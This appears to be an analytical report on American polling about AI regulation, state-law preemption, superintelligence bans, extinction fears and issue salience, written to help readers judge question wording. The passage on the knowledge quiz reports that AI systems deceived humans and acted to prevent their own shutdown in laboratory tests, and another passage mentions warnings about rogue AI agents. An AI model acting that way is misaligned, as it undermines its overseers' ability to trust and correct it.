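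Opponents of preemption have also offered unequal choices. In September 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should prioritise making AI chatbots safer for children or legislation "to advance and subsidize the AI industry". Respondents chose child safety by 9 to 1. Common Sense Media asked voters to choose between protecting children from online dangers and generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth; 86% chose protecting children and 7% chose avoiding regulation. Few people would choose an industry over children, so both results are weak evidence of opinion on preemption.

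A fairer poll would ask half the sample about a ban on state rules with no federal replacement and the other half about a federal law that replaced them, with "not sure" as an answer to both. None of these sponsors appears to have published such a poll. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once. Respondents saw two hypothetical proposals that could differ in purpose (safety or innovation), drafter (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). They chose one and then rated their support for each, so they could reject both. Pollsters could adapt this method to preemption by replacing "national or international" with "state or federal".

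### Safety rules "even if" progress slows

People will support almost any safety rule if the question mentions no downside, so pollsters often include one. Demand Progress reported that 57% of registered voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey published the same autumn, 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup's partner on the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American technological competitiveness, so it had no obvious interest in a cautious answer.

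The wording probably explains much of this 23-point gap. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which suggests the rules already exist, and included data security, which people want for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Demand Progress asked about more oversight, so its 57% is better evidence for a group seeking new legislation, even though the group also quoted Gallup's 80%.

Neither question presents a very difficult trade-off. A real trade-off has to include something that most respondents would be sorry to lose, but slower progress is a benefit to someone who already wants AI to slow down. Public Citizen cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow.

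Pollsters often mention American leadership over China, but its effect depends on which answer option includes it. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between the US being the first country to get extremely powerful AI and a "careful, controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters chose the careful approach. That option also promised protection from America's enemies, so it had much of the same appeal as the other one.

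In a March poll of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the answer for 43%, while 33% said strict rules and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. The 10-point lead for regulation is outside the margin of error but far smaller than the lead Gallup found. An advocate's opponents in Congress are likely to use numbers like these if they talk mostly about China.

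### The University of Maryland survey

Another way to deal with one-sided questions is to give people both sides. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults using briefings and arguments that experts from each side of the debate had reviewed. The questionnaire, published as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took about 20 minutes.

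Respondents first read about the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and economic growth, then about its harms, and then considered five domestic proposals. The most detailed questions were about a proposal to require testing of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents rated five arguments for this proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. They then read the proposal again, scored its acceptability from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

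| Proposal | Arguments for and against | Favour | Republicans | Democrats | Favour in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 5 and 5 | 79% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Audit such AI already in use | None of its own | 78% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| Disclose training data to the government on request | 2 and 2 | 74% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Label public deepfakes | 2 and 2 | 80% | 83% | 81% | 83% |
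| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 2 and 2 | 80% | 83% | 78% | 84% |

The survey can't show how the arguments affected respondents' views, because the researchers didn't ask for a decision before presenting them. Large majorities favoured the proposals after reading serious arguments against most of them. The 2024 figures in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) show that opinion changed little over time.

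A poll that reports only how many people find an argument convincing shows little about what they want Congress to do. For the testing proposal, between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. The figures for the first pair of arguments were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% of respondents must have found both convincing. An opponent of regulation could truthfully report that 69% found a warning about excessive power for federal bureaucrats convincing, even though 79% of the same sample favoured the proposal.

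Some features of the design may have raised support for regulation. Respondents read a description comparing the testing to that of new drugs before they saw any arguments, and they always saw a supporting argument first. The final question had no "not sure" option. On the 0-to-10 scale, 70% scored testing above the midpoint and 15% gave it exactly 5, which the researchers labelled "Just tolerable". So at least 9 points of the 79% in favour came from people who did not rate the proposal above tolerable. Independents were less supportive, with 63% in favour and 52% above the midpoint.

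Groups worried about catastrophic risk should also be careful about what they claim from this survey. The briefing mentioned AI that humans could not control, but described such concerns as long-term or hypothetical. The testing proposal dealt with loans, hiring and public services. The results show support for the principle of testing AI before release, but the survey did not cover tests for the dangers that most concern these groups.

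### Independent polls in 2025 and 2026

Independent pollsters also found majorities for regulation in 2025, usually smaller than the sponsors' largest figures. Public Citizen's list includes two such polls from April. The Pew Research Center found that about six in ten adults, including 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Quinnipiac University found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

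Pew's question is a good model because it lets people worry about either too much regulation or too little. Its result is close to Demand Progress's 57% for more oversight, and well below the group's 79% for making companies prove that their systems are safe. Requiring proof of safety may be more popular than regulation in general. But a Republican office that sees only the 79% will overestimate its voters' support for regulation, since Pew's Republican majority was 55%.

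The 2026 polls show the same pattern. In May, Fox News found that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In July, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported average support of 56% for nine specific proposals in Massachusetts, with Republicans less supportive. That is modest for a strongly Democratic state, and it suggests that not everyone who wants regulation will back a particular bill.

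These polls are much less useful on preemption. The Pew, Quinnipiac and Gallup findings are about whether to regulate, not which level of government should do it. Fox News came closer by asking how much responsibility different bodies should have. In that poll, 51% of voters said the federal government should have a great deal, and 39% said the same of state governments. Voters could choose "a great deal" for both, so the result doesn't show support for preemption, but it doesn't suggest a strong preference for the states either.

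The Institute for Family Studies tried to answer the objection that its polls were biased. Toscano and Stone described its January 2026 survey, in which 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home, as neutrally worded. They cited complaints from some respondents that it was biased towards the AI industry. Those complaints show only that some people who dislike AI wanted harsher questions. The phrase "free to regulate" is also flattering, just as "block" is unflattering.

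There is therefore good independent evidence that voters want AI regulated, but the evidence that they opposed the moratorium comes mainly from polls sponsored by advocacy groups. The agreement among those polls still adds some support, particularly because respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes could have pushed answers to the institute's plainly worded question against its sponsor's position.

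### A checklist for judging a question

- Find the exact question, the answer options and everything respondents read or answered beforehand. A press release often gives only a paraphrase.
- Reverse the question. If people might agree with the opposite statement too, look for a version that asks whether they support or oppose a specific law.
- Look for a "not sure" option. Without one, compare the result with a similar question that had it.
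- Compare the choices with the bill. A question about a national standard is poor evidence on a bill that contains none.
- Check whether the question combines two claims, and which of them people are likely to have answered.
- In a trade-off, ask whether the people who chose safety would mind paying the stated price.
- If the pollster asked the same thing twice, use the answer from before the arguments.
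- Show the wording to someone on the other side. If they would call it a fair description of the bill, a sceptical congressional aide probably will too.

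## Wording questions about superintelligence

Poll questions about superintelligence need more explanation than questions about state AI laws. Voters know what a law is, but superintelligence did not exist when the 2025 polls took place, and people do not share an idea of what it would be. When YouGov (2026) asked American adults in spring 2026 how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, 10% said it already was, 14% said it was not likely at all and 19% were not sure. If a pollster asked such a group about superintelligence without defining it, some would answer with ChatGPT in mind and others would be thinking of a film.

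A pollster has to describe superintelligence before asking about it, and the description can influence the answers. The best 2025 example is the survey the Future of Life Institute published in October, because its pollster, Bryson Gillette, released the descriptions along with the results. The institute believed this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to superintelligence, and it encouraged independent researchers to do more.

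### What respondents read

Respondents read about two kinds of advanced AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

Six examples of superhuman abilities followed. Four were attractive or neutral: scientific discoveries, new technologies, answers to old mathematical and philosophical problems, and better coordination of systems such as global shipping. The other two were more alarming: planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations", for instance in a military campaign, and AI improving itself and designing still better AI.

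Respondents then read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with the controversy between proponents, who expected "enormous benefits", and critics, who warned of "extreme risks".

The sentence about speed is the weakest part. Many researchers expect a rapid transition and many others do not, but respondents heard only about the first group. If the transition took weeks, there would be little time to check that the systems were safe, so the sentence gives people a reason to want development stopped early. But it does not seem to have convinced many respondents, since Bryson Gillette reported that few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. A sponsor could test the sentence's effect with a split sample.

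The rest of the description is reasonable. It does not mention extinction, and it gives proponents and critics a clause each. Some may find it too frightening, but it is unclear what a neutral version should leave out, because a system that exceeded the best humans at nearly every cognitive task could presumably out-plan human organisations.

### Reasons for and against building it

Respondents next rated six possible benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI and six possible risks as reasons not to. The share who called a benefit a good reason ranged from 67% for solving all major scientific challenges to 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness. For the risks, the share ranged from 66% for both extinction and AI becoming impossible to control to 61% for the transformation of human society and values.

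The most popular reason to build superhuman AI had about as much support as the most popular reason not to, and at least 33% of respondents must have called both good (67 + 66 − 100). For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while no risk got above 64%. A technology company could quote these figures as truthfully as the institute quotes the ones that support its own position. The institute was more balanced than most campaigners would be, listing seven benefits and six risks for expert-level AI.

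The institute's summary presents "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But five of the six risks of superhuman AI were within 2 points of one another, so their order means very little.

The scale may also have confused people. About 23% called the extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to worry about. But between 22% and 24% chose "bad" for each of the six risks, which suggests that some people read "bad" as a judgement of the outcome. If so, the survey understated how many people objected to the risks, which worked against the sponsor.

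The wording of another question favours the sponsor more. About two-thirds of respondents gave at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. Anyone who takes "proper" safeguards to mean those that would prevent the harm is bound to answer that harm is likely. The result is therefore little evidence of how people rate the safeguards that companies actually have.

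### Two different results of 64%

The institute reported a figure of 64% for two different questions. In one, respondents chose a single position on how superhuman AI should be developed. The published results are as follows, except that the two figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
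| "Ambiguous", in Bryson Gillette's grouping | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| No position | about 4% |

Bryson Gillette combined the first two rows into a 64% "not bought in" figure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported them separately and disclosed that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. The separate figures are more informative because the 30% want a permanent ban, while the 34% would accept superhuman AI on a condition that most people in the industry would also endorse, at least in public, and they might disagree widely about what would meet it.

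There is a good case for adding the two groups together, though, because neither wants superhuman AI built before anyone can show that it is safe. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition that could be lifted once scientists broadly agreed on safety and the public approved, so people in both groups could support it. The total is misleading only if someone presents it as support for a permanent ban. The institute's summary describes the condition as "scientific agreement" on safety, which is stricter than Bryson Gillette's "confirming", since a company could claim to have confirmed safety on its own.

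The other 64% is the share of respondents who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. This was one of a list of policies that they rated one at a time, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Based on the topline results alone, as little as 28% of the sample (64 + 64 − 100) could belong to both 64% groups.

The pause question also covered more technology. If respondents took "advanced AI" to include expert-level AI, a pause would stop that as well. Yet only 57% chose to ban expert-level AI or hold it back until it was safe, so at least 7% of the sample would have supported pausing something they had not asked to hold back in the other question. This small difference is what one would expect if people say yes more easily when they rate policies one by one.

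### Support for nearly every policy

The rest of the policy list shows stronger signs of acquiescence. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and regulation like that of pharmaceuticals had about the same. Regulation "like software" ranked third, although it is much looser, since American software companies rarely need permission to release a product. It ranked above the pause, so it must have had at least 64% support. At least 37% of respondents therefore supported both heavy regulation and regulation like software.

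Some of them may not have known how little regulation software gets. That does not explain the answers of people who said they worked in AI or machine learning. 52% of them supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, their most popular policy, so at least 4% must have supported both. The sample of AI workers was probably small and may have included some fraudulent respondents. Similarly, 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was among their three favourite policies.

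The 73% still has some value despite these overlaps, because only 12% opposed strong regulation, and that figure is hard to explain by acquiescence alone. On the question about how to develop superhuman AI, respondents had to choose one position, so they could not agree with everything, and 64% chose one of the two most cautious. For a congressional office, this 64% is therefore better evidence than the 73% or the 64% for a pause.

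### From 5% to "95% of Americans"

The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, drew the boldest conclusion from the survey. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

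The 95% includes about 4% with no position, 16% whom the institute's own pollster called ambiguous, and about 11% who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes, which in practice means competition between companies. None of these people said they opposed a race. Of the same respondents, 59% said competition with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

Tegmark could correctly reply that a race means going as fast as possible, and that almost everyone offered that option chose another. The institute also notes that leading companies openly describe themselves as racing. But rejecting the most extreme of several options is weak evidence of opposition to what the others would lead to. By the same reasoning, 70% of Americans do not want superhuman AI banned for ever. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found in March 2026 that only 2% thought AI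 was advancing too slowly. "98% of Americans don't want faster AI" would be true in the same sense, but that 98% includes 26% who thought the pace was right and 15% who were not sure.

The press release also described the 5% as the share who "support the current status quo of unregulated development". That answer option mentioned speed, not regulation, and responses to the policy list suggest that more than 5% support unregulated development. People with low scores on the survey's AI quiz made up 15% of the sample, and 39% of them supported unrestricted development, so they alone account for nearly 6% of all respondents (0.15 × 39%). Acquiescence probably inflated that support, but if the institute discounts it for that reason, it must also discount the 73%.

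Bryson Gillette's slides are inconsistent about how many people are "bought in" to expert-level AI. The executive summary puts the share at just under one in ten, and a later slide puts it at 17%. A sceptical aide who noticed the difference would have reason to doubt the other numbers.

An independent poll two months later gave respondents a reason to favour speed. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that managed the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Two in ten chose rapid advancement, four times the institute's 5%, though the comparison is loose because Fox News asked about AI in general. A very large majority still favoured caution, so a sponsor can make nearly as strong a case by quoting 80% from Fox News instead of the 95% reached by subtracting the institute's 5% from 100%.

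### The knowledge score

The Future of Life Institute also argued that informed people were more cautious. Respondents said whether AI already had each ability on a list, would have it by some date or would never have it. Bryson Gillette then grouped them by number of correct answers into high (12 to 16), moderate (8 to 11) and low scorers (7 or fewer). Among high scorers, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. Similarly, 79% of high scorers considered extinction a good reason not to build it, compared with 48% of low scorers.

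With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The doubts are about what the score measures.

The pollster and its client decided which answers were correct. Most people would accept some of them, for example that AI can recommend films and cannot feel genuine emotions. Others are closer to the political argument. Respondents earned one point for saying that AI could already deceive humans and another for saying that it could already act to prevent its own shutdown. The scoring is defensible because AI systems had done both in laboratory tests by the autumn of 2025, but whether doing something in a test means that AI can "already" do it is a matter of judgement. Anyone who believes both things has good reason to be wary of superhuman AI, and the two points are enough to move a person from a moderate score (11) to a high one (13). Part of the link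 between knowledge and caution may therefore be built into the score. The institute could settle this by recalculating the scores without those two items.

Age and education may explain some of the rest. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and more than half had been to college, while low scorers were younger and most had not been to college. Older people were generally more cautious about superhuman AI. Low scorers were also less likely to call most of the *benefits* good reasons. For example, 54% of them called ending scarcity a good reason, compared with 71% of high scorers. People who rush through a survey would tend to do badly on the quiz and give weak or random answers elsewhere, which would produce the same pattern.

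Among people who were bought in to superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, and 42% used it daily. More than half of those who were not bought in said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding. An industry lobbyist could use these figures to argue that caution comes from unfamiliarity, but the link between claimed knowledge and worry isn't consistent across surveys. In a YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

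The institute is right to prefer a quiz to self-assessment, because people judge their own expertise poorly. It could also make the simpler point that the cautious side led at every level of knowledge, which does not depend on the quiz being fair. Even among low scorers, 49% were not bought in and 23% were.

### Concern about human extinction

Questions about whether AI could end humanity are older than questions about superintelligence and need less explanation, but small changes in wording matter just as much. The institute quoted YouGov's March 2025 finding that 37% of adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Eighteen months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

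Other pollsters got results that differed from both of these. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll on whether AI could threaten civilisation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely.

A Politico poll in September 2026 asked about the level of risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), described this as fear, and Landymore (2026) described it as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

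| Poll | Date | What respondents agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Concerned that AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 37% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | The same | 45% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from Reuters | May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Politico, from Common Dreams | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
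| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

All of these results can be accurate at once. The same person might think extinction is unlikely, see a moderate risk of it and be very concerned, because even a small chance of everyone dying is worth worrying about. The percentages mostly go up as the claim gets weaker. YouGov asked about something that *will* happen, while Quinnipiac asked about something that *could potentially* threaten survival, which is much easier to be concerned about.

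YouGov has repeated its question for years, so its results can be used to estimate how much of the 36-point gap between 37% and 73% is due to time. Concern was 46% when YouGov first asked in 2023, and nearly the same with a more neutral version of the question. It was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), fell to 36% in late 2024, then rose to 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. Time therefore accounts for about 8 points of the gap up to that spring.

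Answers to other repeated questions shifted by similar amounts. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an 11-point rise in the year to March 2026 on Quinnipiac's version, which asked about harm in people's daily lives.

How the polls handle undecided people accounts for about 8 more points of the gap. YouGov offers "not sure" on screen, and 18% chose it in spring 2026, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers for its July 2026 survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and people may be less likely to tell an interviewer that they don't know. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's 45% to 55% and Quinnipiac's 73% to 74%, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to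 about 20.

Those 20 points reflect both the wording and whatever changed between April and September 2026, though wording is probably the larger part. In 2023, the Reuters/Ipsos figure was 15 points above YouGov's at about the same time. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life went only from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, though fear of extinction may have changed differently after that summer's warnings about rogue AI agents. A reasonable guess is that time explains 10 to 15 of the 36 points, and the wording and the missing "not sure" option explain the rest.

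Fear that AI will end humanity has also risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A group that tells a Republican office that fear of extinction is rising fast would mostly be describing other politicians' voters.

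Even YouGov's question may not measure a settled belief. In early 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. That was slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone, even though "a technology" covers both AI and nuclear weapons. Naming a particular danger seems to bring it to mind. AI also ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction in YouGov's 2023 polling, so part of the concern may be a general readiness to worry about extinction when asked.

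The institute was more careful with this evidence than with the 5% figure. Its October 2025 survey release quoted the lower figure from March, even though YouGov's June figure of 43% was already available.

### Asking about a ban in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, pollsters could ask about an actual proposal. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A week later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group.

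Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) gives the results. The AI Policy Institute had asked about a ban in three different ways in June, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording.

| Poll, 2026 | Question | For stopping | Against, or for less | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
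| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or required safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams, September | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% | about 7% |
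| Bryson Gillette, from Mousicos, September | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Four options on the pace of AI | 30% stop | 47% slow down | Not comparable |

The first three rows come from the same 1,007 interviews, so the differences between them can't come from opinion changing over time. The 82% figure comes from an agree-or-disagree question asked right after a statement that there was "a serious risk of losing control". The second and third questions described almost the same ban, which would last until research had proved that more powerful systems were safe. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards, including some to stop AI from evading human control. People who want protection will choose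 whichever option offers it, and most of them saw no need for a ban when safeguards were available.

Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, or to slow down, and 30% chose to stop. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found 64% support for a very similar pause when respondents rated it by itself. Polls that repeated the same questions show people becoming more worried over that year, so support should have risen. The most likely reason it was lower is that Quinnipiac also offered a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

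The Data for Progress figure of 68% has some of the same weaknesses as the pause result. People judged one proposal without an alternative, and the bill combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The poll also came out before the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. The plan by then included a new federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Still, wording alone can't explain a lead of 43 points, and the result is fair evidence that voters would not be horrified by a member of Congress who backed the bill.

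Bryson Gillette's 2026 question is the most useful of these for judging the institute's 2025 survey, because the same firm conducted both polls. It defined superintelligent AI in one line, as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The question was about companies building it, so any tendency of respondents to agree would have *lowered* the share opposed, which was 58%. That is a little below the institute's 64% but nearly twice the 30% who had wanted superhuman AI never developed. If opinion had not changed much, many of the 34% who would accept it once shown to be safe must have opposed it when asked for a plain answer. This supports the institute's decision to count them as opposed to building it now.

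The 21% figure is awkward for groups lobbying for a ban, because an office that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill can cite it against the 68% figure. The 21% figure also comes from an organisation that wants stricter oversight of AI. The ban's supporters can reply that "required safety measures" is an attractive phrase for rules that nobody has written yet. They can add that the AI Policy Institute told respondents that guardrails would keep AI under human control, but did not ask whether they believed such guardrails would work.

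## Measuring whether voters would act on their opinions

A voter can oppose preemption when a pollster asks about it and never think of it again. In an election for Congress, voters usually choose between two candidates, each with a party and dozens of positions. An opinion on AI changes that choice only if the voter knows that the candidates differ on the issue and cares about that difference more than about the reasons to vote the other way. An issue's salience is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues.

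A large majority may not worry a legislator if few voters would base their vote on the issue. Suppose 80% of a district's voters oppose preemption, but only 1% would decide their vote on it, and that 1% would otherwise split evenly between the candidates. If they split 80 to 20 against a member who backs preemption, the member loses 0.3% of the total vote and the opponent gains as much, so the member's lead shrinks by 0.6 points. Very few House races are that close. If 10% of voters decided on the issue, the lead would shrink by 6 points, and many more members would have to take the issue into account.

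Low salience also means that a Republican who defies party leaders over preemption is unlikely to lose many votes for it in a general election. An opinion poll can therefore reassure an office that already leans towards the sponsor's position, even if it puts little pressure on one that doesn't.

### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

Every month Gallup asks about 1,000 adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The category closest to AI in the results is "Advancement of computers/technology", which fewer than 0.5% of people named in March 2025 (Gallup, 2025). The share was still below 0.5% that October and November and was 1% in December, according to Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026). In October, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 16% immigration and 10% the economy in general.

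The category stood at 1% in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* in September 2026. In a sample of this size, 1% is about ten people, so the rise since early 2025 could easily be due to chance.

These figures may slightly understate concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment". They also count only the problems that people put first. In October 2025, abortion and gun control were each named by 1% of respondents, yet both issues have committed voters and organisations that can put pressure on a member of Congress. AI safety groups would need to show that they have such voters too.

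Other pollsters tried different questions in 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* uses a survey of 8,559 people to rank 39 issues by importance. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts to choose from a list which issue Congress should make a top priority. For the Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates to talk about.

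| Poll, 2026 | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, January | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress, from a list | 1% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | One issue candidates should discuss, in the respondent's own words | Below 4% |
| Gallup, September | Most important problem, in the respondent's own words | 1% (all technology) |

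AI was becoming more important to voters, though from a very low base. Blue Rose Research found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year, but Navigator Research added AI to its list of issues only in May 2026. Even then, more of Navigator's respondents chose government overreach (6%) or election integrity (5%) than chose AI. In Pew's July survey, 29% of registered voters wanted to hear about the economy, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living.

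Daniller and colleagues also asked adults which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, the next highest figure. Voters therefore learn little about AI from party labels, which makes the issue harder to vote on. A sponsor could argue more hopefully that neither party had yet won the issue, so either might gain from taking it up.

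Congressional staff had a similar impression of voters' priorities. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. While 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, 6% picked AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff picked AI at nearly the same rate.

### "Less likely to support"

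Poll sponsors often try to connect opinions to votes by asking whether a position would make people more or less likely to support a candidate or bill. In a May 2025 Common Sense Media poll, 52% of voters said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said it made them more likely.

That result is about support for a bill, and someone could like the bill less because of the moratorium but still vote for a representative who backed it. Many of the 52% presumably already opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, so they had no support to withdraw.

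Demand Progress' *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) reports a poll that asked likely voters directly about members of Congress. It found that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member who backed a bill to stop states regulating AI, while 15% and 14% would be more likely to. Majorities of both groups would also think less of Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the party's leaders in the House and Senate, if they supported such a bill. The poll was published on 5 December, three days after Republican leaders gave up on putting preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill.

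Questions that ask whether a candidate's position would make people more or less likely to vote for them are poor measures of changes in votes. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) used survey experiments to test questions that ask people how a piece of information changed their views, and found that respondents often report what they think now instead of how much their views changed. A voter who dislikes preemption may therefore say "less likely" to express that dislike, even if the issue wouldn't affect their vote.

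The sponsors' figures fit this explanation. In Common Sense Media's poll, 59% opposed the moratorium and 52% were less likely to support the bill. In Demand Progress's poll, 70% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose preemption and 61% were less likely to support a member who backed it; among independents, the figures were 79% and 68%. The second figure is 7 to 11 points lower each time, as one would expect if people mostly treated the two questions as the same. The "less likely" result therefore adds little to the ordinary question about support and opposition, though some people might still change their vote.

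The "more likely" answers look even less reliable. Only 4% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to support preemption, yet 14% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who backed it. A few may like Democrats who break with their leaders. Others probably misread the question or chose an answer at random.

Demand Progress's question also left out the opponent. In a general election, a Democrat angry about preemption would usually have to stay home or vote for a Republican, whose party leaders were pushing for it. The threat is more believable in a primary, where voters can choose another Democrat. A sponsor making that argument should interview likely primary voters and name a realistic alternative.

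An experiment would be better evidence than asking respondents to guess how a candidate's position would affect their vote. The pollster describes two candidates to everyone but tells only a randomly chosen half of the sample that one of them backed preemption. The difference in that candidate's support between the two halves measures the effect of the information.

The drawback is that a large enough sample is expensive. With 1,000 people in each half and a close race, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or 4.4 points. Detecting an effect of only 2 points takes about 4,800 people in each half, several times the size of most of the 2025 polls. Even then, the measured effect would probably be too large, because voters in a real campaign hear about many other things and may never hear about preemption.

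Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026, and estimated how much each video increased support for Democrats. Videos with populist messages about AI increased support more than videos on other topics. This is some of the best evidence that AI as an issue can change votes, at least as measured in surveys.

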